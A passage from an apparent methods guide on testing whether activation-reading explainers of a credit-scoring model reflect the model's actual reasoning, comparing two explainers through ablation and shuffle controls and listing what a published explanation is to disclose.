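A looks much better in normal use, but removing the activations lowers its score by only 6 points. The standard error of such a difference is about 5 points, so the drop could be chance. This alone doesn't discredit A, because the officer and the model might rely on the same factors. The other controls do discredit it, because A's answers follow the notes when the auditors shuffle them and hardly ever follow the model when the model's reasons change.

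B loses 15 points without the activations, about three standard errors. When the auditors replace the activations or retrain the model, B names the new factor far more often than guessing would. With random weights, it falls back to what it can infer from the application. B is therefore the better explainer of this model, although it is right less often. It is wrong nearly half the time, so the bank shouldn't send B's answer to an applicant when four reruns of the model would settle the question.

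### What to disclose

A published explanation should come with enough information for a reader to tell where its claims could have come from:

- everything the explainer received for this explanation, including labels, captions, notes and the input text;
- what the explainer learned from, and which person or model wrote those texts;
- its accuracy with and without the activations, and the results of the other controls;
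- how many layers, prompts or samples the developers tried, and how they chose among them;
- for a model with a side channel, what it predicts when the side channel is off;
- which claims someone tested by intervening on the model, and how much the output changed.

For explainer B, a short version could read: "This explainer reads the application and the scoring model's activations. It was trained on deletion experiments. It names the main factor correctly in 52% of cases, compared with 37% without the activations. We have not tested this explanation by deleting the factor it names."
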